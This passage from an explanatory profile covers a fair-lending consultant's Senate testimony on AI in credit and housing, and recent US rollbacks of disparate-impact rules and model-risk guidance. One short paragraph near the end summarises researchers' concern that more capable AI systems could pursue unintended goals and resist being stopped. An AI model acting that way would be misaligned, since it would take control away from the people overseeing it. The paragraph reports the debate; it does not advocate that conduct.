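The main claim about BLDS is Schmidt's 70% figure for credit cards, which nobody outside the firm has confirmed. If the figure is right, much of the firm's lending work is in the part of the market where federal law has since changed most.

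### The retreat from disparate impact

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, on April 23, 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and rules that include disparate-impact liability. It also calls for a review of pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on such liability.

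Agencies then began to change their own rules. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) told its staff in September 2025 to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. In December, the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions of one of its regulations. In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its disparate-impact rules for housing (Federal Register, 2026).

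The largest change for Schmidt's clients came from the CFPB. Since 1977, Regulation B had said that Congress intended an "effects test", based on *Griggs*, to apply to credit. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed this test and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21.

An agency can change its regulation but not the statute, so the dispute over disparate-impact claims has moved to the courts. The CFPB argues that the act's wording does not support these claims and matters more than how long people have relied on the old rule. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that courts and regulators read the act as allowing them for 50 years, while Congress amended it several times without objecting. The National Fair Housing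 Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule. Its lawyers include Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending model. The October lawsuit that Rouzer announced is a separate case in Massachusetts, brought by the National Urban League and a state association of community development corporations.

A good deal of the law remains in place, but it varies with the kind of decision:

| Decision | Federal law | State and local law |
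|---|---|---|
| Mortgages and home-equity loans | The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court held in 2015 | State fair-housing laws; Maryland strengthened its own in May 2026 |
| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | The CFPB denies that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact; two lawsuits challenge this | Some states' credit and civil-rights laws, including New York's |
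| Hiring and promotion | Title VII still allows private claims, but federal agencies give them low priority | State employment laws; New York City's audit requirement |

New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal under state law. NCLC also lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strong statutes. Insurance has its own state rules. On G2, a software review site, SolasAI describes its tools as a way to comply with a Colorado law against unfair discrimination by insurers.

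### What this means for demand

The CFPB expects lenders to do less testing. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, summarizes the bureau's forecast of lower compliance costs and less monitoring, training and litigation. The bureau had no data to quantify the savings, and it acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

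Lawyers who advise lenders have been more cautious. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* tells lenders to shift their attention to disparate treatment and proxies but to keep analyzing disparate impact, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still require them to avoid it. Under the new federal Regulation B, it is still illegal for a lender to use a neutral-looking variable as a stand-in for a protected trait with the intention of favoring or harming people. Beacon tests for proxies as well as disparities, although software can show that a variable works as a proxy but not why a lender chose it.

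Demand will therefore probably fall most among lenders who tested only because federal examiners might ask. A national card issuer has less reason to stop because it still has customers in New York and New Jersey, and once it has tested a model for those states, testing it for the rest of the country adds little cost. A small lender in a state with weak laws could save more by stopping the tests, and small lenders were the customers Schmidt hoped to reach with the 2023 update.

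Neither BLDS nor SolasAI gives sales figures in its announcements, so the effect on their business is unknown, but SolasAI has broadened what it sells. In 2023 it described itself mainly as a company that removes bias from models, and in 2026 as an "AI governance platform" that also monitors and validates them. Bradley said customers had asked for the wider service. The wider service also gives SolasAI something to sell to a bank that no longer worries about disparate impact but still has to show its regulators that its models work.

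## What has he told lawmakers and practitioners about AI?

On January 31, 2024, Schmidt gave his fullest public account of how the law should treat AI to a Senate housing subcommittee chaired by Tina Smith of Minnesota. At the time, federal agencies were still enforcing disparate-impact law, and he thought they were handling AI well. The other witnesses were Vanessa Perry, interim dean of George Washington University's business school, and Lisa Rice, president of the National Fair Housing Alliance. Each witness had five minutes to speak before the senators asked questions, and Schmidt answered more in writing.

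### People make the decisions

Technology companies, Schmidt wrote in his testimony, often imply that nobody can do much about what an algorithm produces. He called this idea dangerous and easy to disprove, because people make decisions throughout the building of a model and the law can regulate those decisions. For a model that predicts mortgage delinquency, he listed five:

1. What counts as delinquency, such as 60 or 90 days without payment.
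2. Which data the model learns from. Past payments are clearly relevant, but education or shopping history may not be.
3. Which type of algorithm to use, which affects whether anyone can explain the results.
4. Whether the model is accurate enough, and for whom. It might work well for people with strong credit and badly for those with weak credit.
5. How to use the score, including where to set the cutoff and what else to consider.

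The definition chosen in the first decision can change which borrowers a model treats as bad risks. Suppose that 70 of a lender's past borrowers went 60 days without paying, but 40 of them caught up before 90 days. All 70 count as failures under a 60-day definition, but only 30 do under a 90-day one. A model trained on the 60-day definition will learn to treat people like those 40 as bad risks, and an accuracy test that uses the same definition will not reveal the problem. The lender may still have a reason to choose 60 days, since late payments cost it money even when they arrive.

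The argument works best for a lender that builds its own models. A lender that buys a finished model makes only the last two decisions, and the supplier makes the others. In his written answers, Schmidt said that regulators had generally not held outside suppliers to the standards that large lenders must meet.

### Automated home valuation

His main case study was the automated valuation model (AVM), which estimates a home's price from data such as its size, location and the sale prices of similar homes. Lenders use these estimates to decide whether to offer a loan and on what terms. Schmidt cited a 2022 realtors' survey in which a human appraisal cost $500 on average and typically took 14 days. An AVM produces an estimate almost instantly and costs its owner almost nothing to run. It could help most in rural areas, where appraisals are hard to get.

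An AVM may also be fairer than a person. Schmidt described a lawsuit by a Black couple whose home appraised for nearly 60% more after they removed signs that Black people lived there. A well-built AVM has no information about the owners' race, so this kind of bias is unlikely. But an AVM has to use location to be accurate, and American house prices reflect a long history of discrimination by location.

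At the hearing, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada said that homes in most of Las Vegas's Black neighborhoods were undervalued by at least 12%. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 in a white neighborhood and an identical one sells for $176,000 in a Black neighborhood. A biased appraiser might value the second at $160,000 because of its owners' race. An AVM could correct that to $176,000, but the $24,000 gap between the neighborhoods would remain.

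Cortez Masto asked how to keep that gap out of the models. Schmidt conceded that some of it would get in, said AVMs were perhaps "a small step in the right direction", and recommended searching for less discriminatory alternatives. Such a search can only partly solve the problem, because an alternative would still be judged on how well it predicts sale prices. If discrimination has lowered those prices, a model that closed the gap would look inaccurate.

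Rice suggested valuing homes by what they would cost to rebuild instead, a method her organization had worked with insurers to adopt. She also warned that AVMs perform worse in rural areas and in mostly Black or Latino ones, and said they were 15% accurate in some communities, without explaining how accuracy was measured. Her proposal would address the biased prices more directly, but a lender also needs to know what it could sell the house for if the borrower defaults, and rebuilding costs are a poor guide to that.

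### Principles instead of detailed rules

Schmidt gave Congress four principles for regulating AI:

- Materiality means that the systems with the most potential to harm or benefit people get the most oversight. A company should spend more time reviewing a model that approves loans than one that chooses whom to send advertisements.
- Fairness means that regulators expect companies to look for discrimination and reduce it, using the existing law on disparate treatment and disparate impact.
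- Accountability gives people a right to appeal important decisions, and consequences to companies that use AI irresponsibly.
- Transparency requires clear explanations of a system's decisions.

He preferred principles to detailed rules because companies tend to meet each detailed requirement without building better models, and because technical requirements go out of date. He also saw little need to start over, telling the senators that existing regulations already covered 90% of the subject.

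Perry wanted new federal laws. She and her colleagues had proposed five tests for AI in mortgage lending, the strictest of which required a model to significantly increase access to credit. The disparate-impact test that Schmidt relied on has no such requirement, and Perry admitted that hers was stricter than existing law. In her written answers, she suggested a tax credit for lenders who could show that a new system would approve more low- and moderate-income homebuyers.

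Rice took a position between the two. She agreed at the hearing that many existing laws applied to AI, but her written testimony also called for comprehensive legislation. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) asked Congress for required audits, public access to key data and consumer ownership of personal data, among other things. Rice's example of a gap in the law was software that recommends rents to many landlords in the same area. Her organization had tried to use fair housing and antitrust law against it, without enough success.

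Schmidt's approach depended more than theirs on agencies willing to enforce old laws. He praised the CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and wanted them to continue in the same direction. The CFPB has since declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Schmidt knew this was possible. When he recommended the disparate-impact framework to the senators, he included the act only "potentially" and added that the courts would decide.

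Smith also asked about the states, and Schmidt praised a new insurance circular from New York's financial regulator, saying he "could have written the thing" himself. Perry worried that differing state rules would be hard on smaller businesses. Lenders now face much the same problem with state discrimination laws.

### Opaque models and bad ones

When Smith asked about "black box" models, whose reasoning nobody can follow, Schmidt questioned whether anyone should use them for high-risk decisions. He said people had learned to build accurate models that were fairly easy to understand, after years of assuming that an accurate model had to be opaque. He expected these models to become much more common in important decisions.

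His written testimony illustrates the difference with a simple home valuation model. Each bedroom adds $50,000, each additional bathroom $25,000 and each 100 square feet $5,000. An extension of 200 square feet with a bedroom and a bathroom therefore adds:

$50,000 + $25,000 + 2 × $5,000 = $85,000

Anyone can check this, but in a more complex model, an extra 100 square feet might add anything from nothing to $50,000, depending on the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Schmidt acknowledged that the complex model would be more accurate in this case, so some trade-off remains. He also wrote after the hearing that black-box algorithms were already quite common in housing, including in appraisals, loan approvals and renter screening.

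Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked Schmidt which of his principles most needed improvement. He chose fairness, but spoke mainly about poorly built models. He said model quality was low across all industries, though finance was "light years ahead" of the rest, and he wanted smaller lenders and healthcare to have governance like that of the big banks. He blamed data scientists who were "drunk on algorithms" and did not stop to ask what they were doing. He proposed making them explain what they had put into a model and why, with lawyers and compliance staff there to question them. He tells clients that lawyers make the best data scientists because they are the most skeptical people in the room. These were his impressions as a consultant, and he gave no figures to support them.

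### What he asked for in writing

Schmidt's written answers are more specific than his testimony. He also went further in them, asking for legislation that would clearly require a search for a less discriminatory alternative and let regulators decide which methods were acceptable. The request fits his preference for principles, since Congress would set the duty and leave out the technical details. The law would also create customers for SolasAI. He reported "significant positive results" from such searches but gave no numbers.

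Schmidt also wanted a clearer line between disparate impact and the use of proxies, and he gave two examples from shopping data. Where a person buys clothes is almost certainly a proxy for sex. The share of disposable income a person spends on clothes may not be, even if it correlates with sex, provided that it predicts the outcome well. Regulators had given no clear guidance on where between these two examples a variable becomes a proxy.

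Avoiding such variables puts some applicants at a disadvantage. Schmidt thought the data on people with long credit histories was generally good, but he found the newer sources that lenders use for everyone else uneven, with gaps that often follow racial lines. A lender that refuses to use these newer sources may have to reject everyone without a credit history. If it uses them, it can accept some of these people, but perhaps too few from a protected group. He thought this was a question of public policy that companies could not safely settle on their own.

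He wanted regulators to set out ways to test the reliability of methods for explaining rejections to applicants, without requiring any particular method. He thought that every method has flaws and that one written into a rule could soon be obsolete.

### The banking guidance he relied on

The standard he most wanted other industries to copy was the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly in 2011. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning that informed people with no stake in a model examine it critically and have enough influence to get it changed. Under the guidance, banks should also keep a list of their models and validate those they buy as well as those they build.

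Schmidt partly credited these standards for the lending industry's resilience since the 2008–2009 housing crisis. Banks also had to hold more capital after the crisis, so it is hard to say how much the standards contributed. They were written to protect banks from bad models, but they can help applicants indirectly by making someone question a variable or a definition before the model is used.

Regulators replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and validation but asks less of banks:

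| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All those the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its risks |
| Definition of model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
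| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed | Excluded as new and fast-changing |
| Banks that do not follow it | Told to make their policies consistent with it | No criticism from supervisors for that alone |

Generative AI produces text or images, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

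Some of the revision is close to what Schmidt recommended. It puts more weight on materiality and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. He had told the senators that an Excel spreadsheet should not face the same oversight as a model scoring millions of people. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the changes as principles-based and more flexible, which he also wanted. But he wanted regulators to enforce the principles, and he wanted smaller lenders to have strong governance too. The regulators have mostly exempted smaller banks and made the guidance unenforceable for the rest.

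The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance to national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

Regulators still supervise banks' use of AI, however. A separate OCC (2026) framework helps examiners assess banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. It covers risk tiers, testing and independent challenge. State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reported in September that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. Many of the smaller banks that SR 26-2 leaves out could therefore still have to explain their models to an examiner.

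### Present harms and science fiction

At the end of his written testimony, Schmidt wrote that AI's most significant harms were real-world problems such as discrimination, privacy violations, unaccountable decisions and fraud, not "the fantastical scenarios often depicted in science fiction". He repeated this a month later in Schmidt (2024), a trade article in *Tech Trends* adapted from the testimony. He told the senators that generative AI was amazing and that deepfakes might harm democracy, but he worried that both would distract people from the ordinary models already used in housing. In his written answers, he called AI overhyped.

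Researchers who take extinction risk seriously still reject this ranking in 2026. They argue that AI systems more capable than people could pursue unintended goals, and that people might be unable to stop them. They are not reassured that this has not happened yet, because nobody could learn from such a mistake afterwards.

Schmidt made all these remarks in early 2024. AI has progressed rapidly in the nearly three years since, so they may not reflect his current views. His case for regulating credit models does not depend on what more advanced systems may do, because a lender's choice of data or cutoff affects applicants either way.

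### Talks and a board seat

Schmidt has made similar points to people who build and check models, including at the 2022 NIST workshop. He and Stephens were also on the panel announced on Meetup, which Hall moderated. It took place no later than 2021, since Stephens was still at BLDS.

Schmidt was due to speak at the AI Summit New York on December 6, 2023, in a session on training existing staff to use AI responsibly. Eight weeks later, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota asked him how to prepare the AI workforce. Schmidt replied that he liked to hire English and history majors and teach them statistics, because they were the thoughtful ones. As proof that people can learn the technical side late, he said that the first program he wrote in Python became his company, which he said he had founded four years earlier. That would put the founding around 2020, four years after the start date SolasAI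 has claimed.

The summit's profile also lists him as a board member of the Foundation for Best Practices in Machine Learning, a nonprofit that publishes guidelines for building and managing models responsibly.
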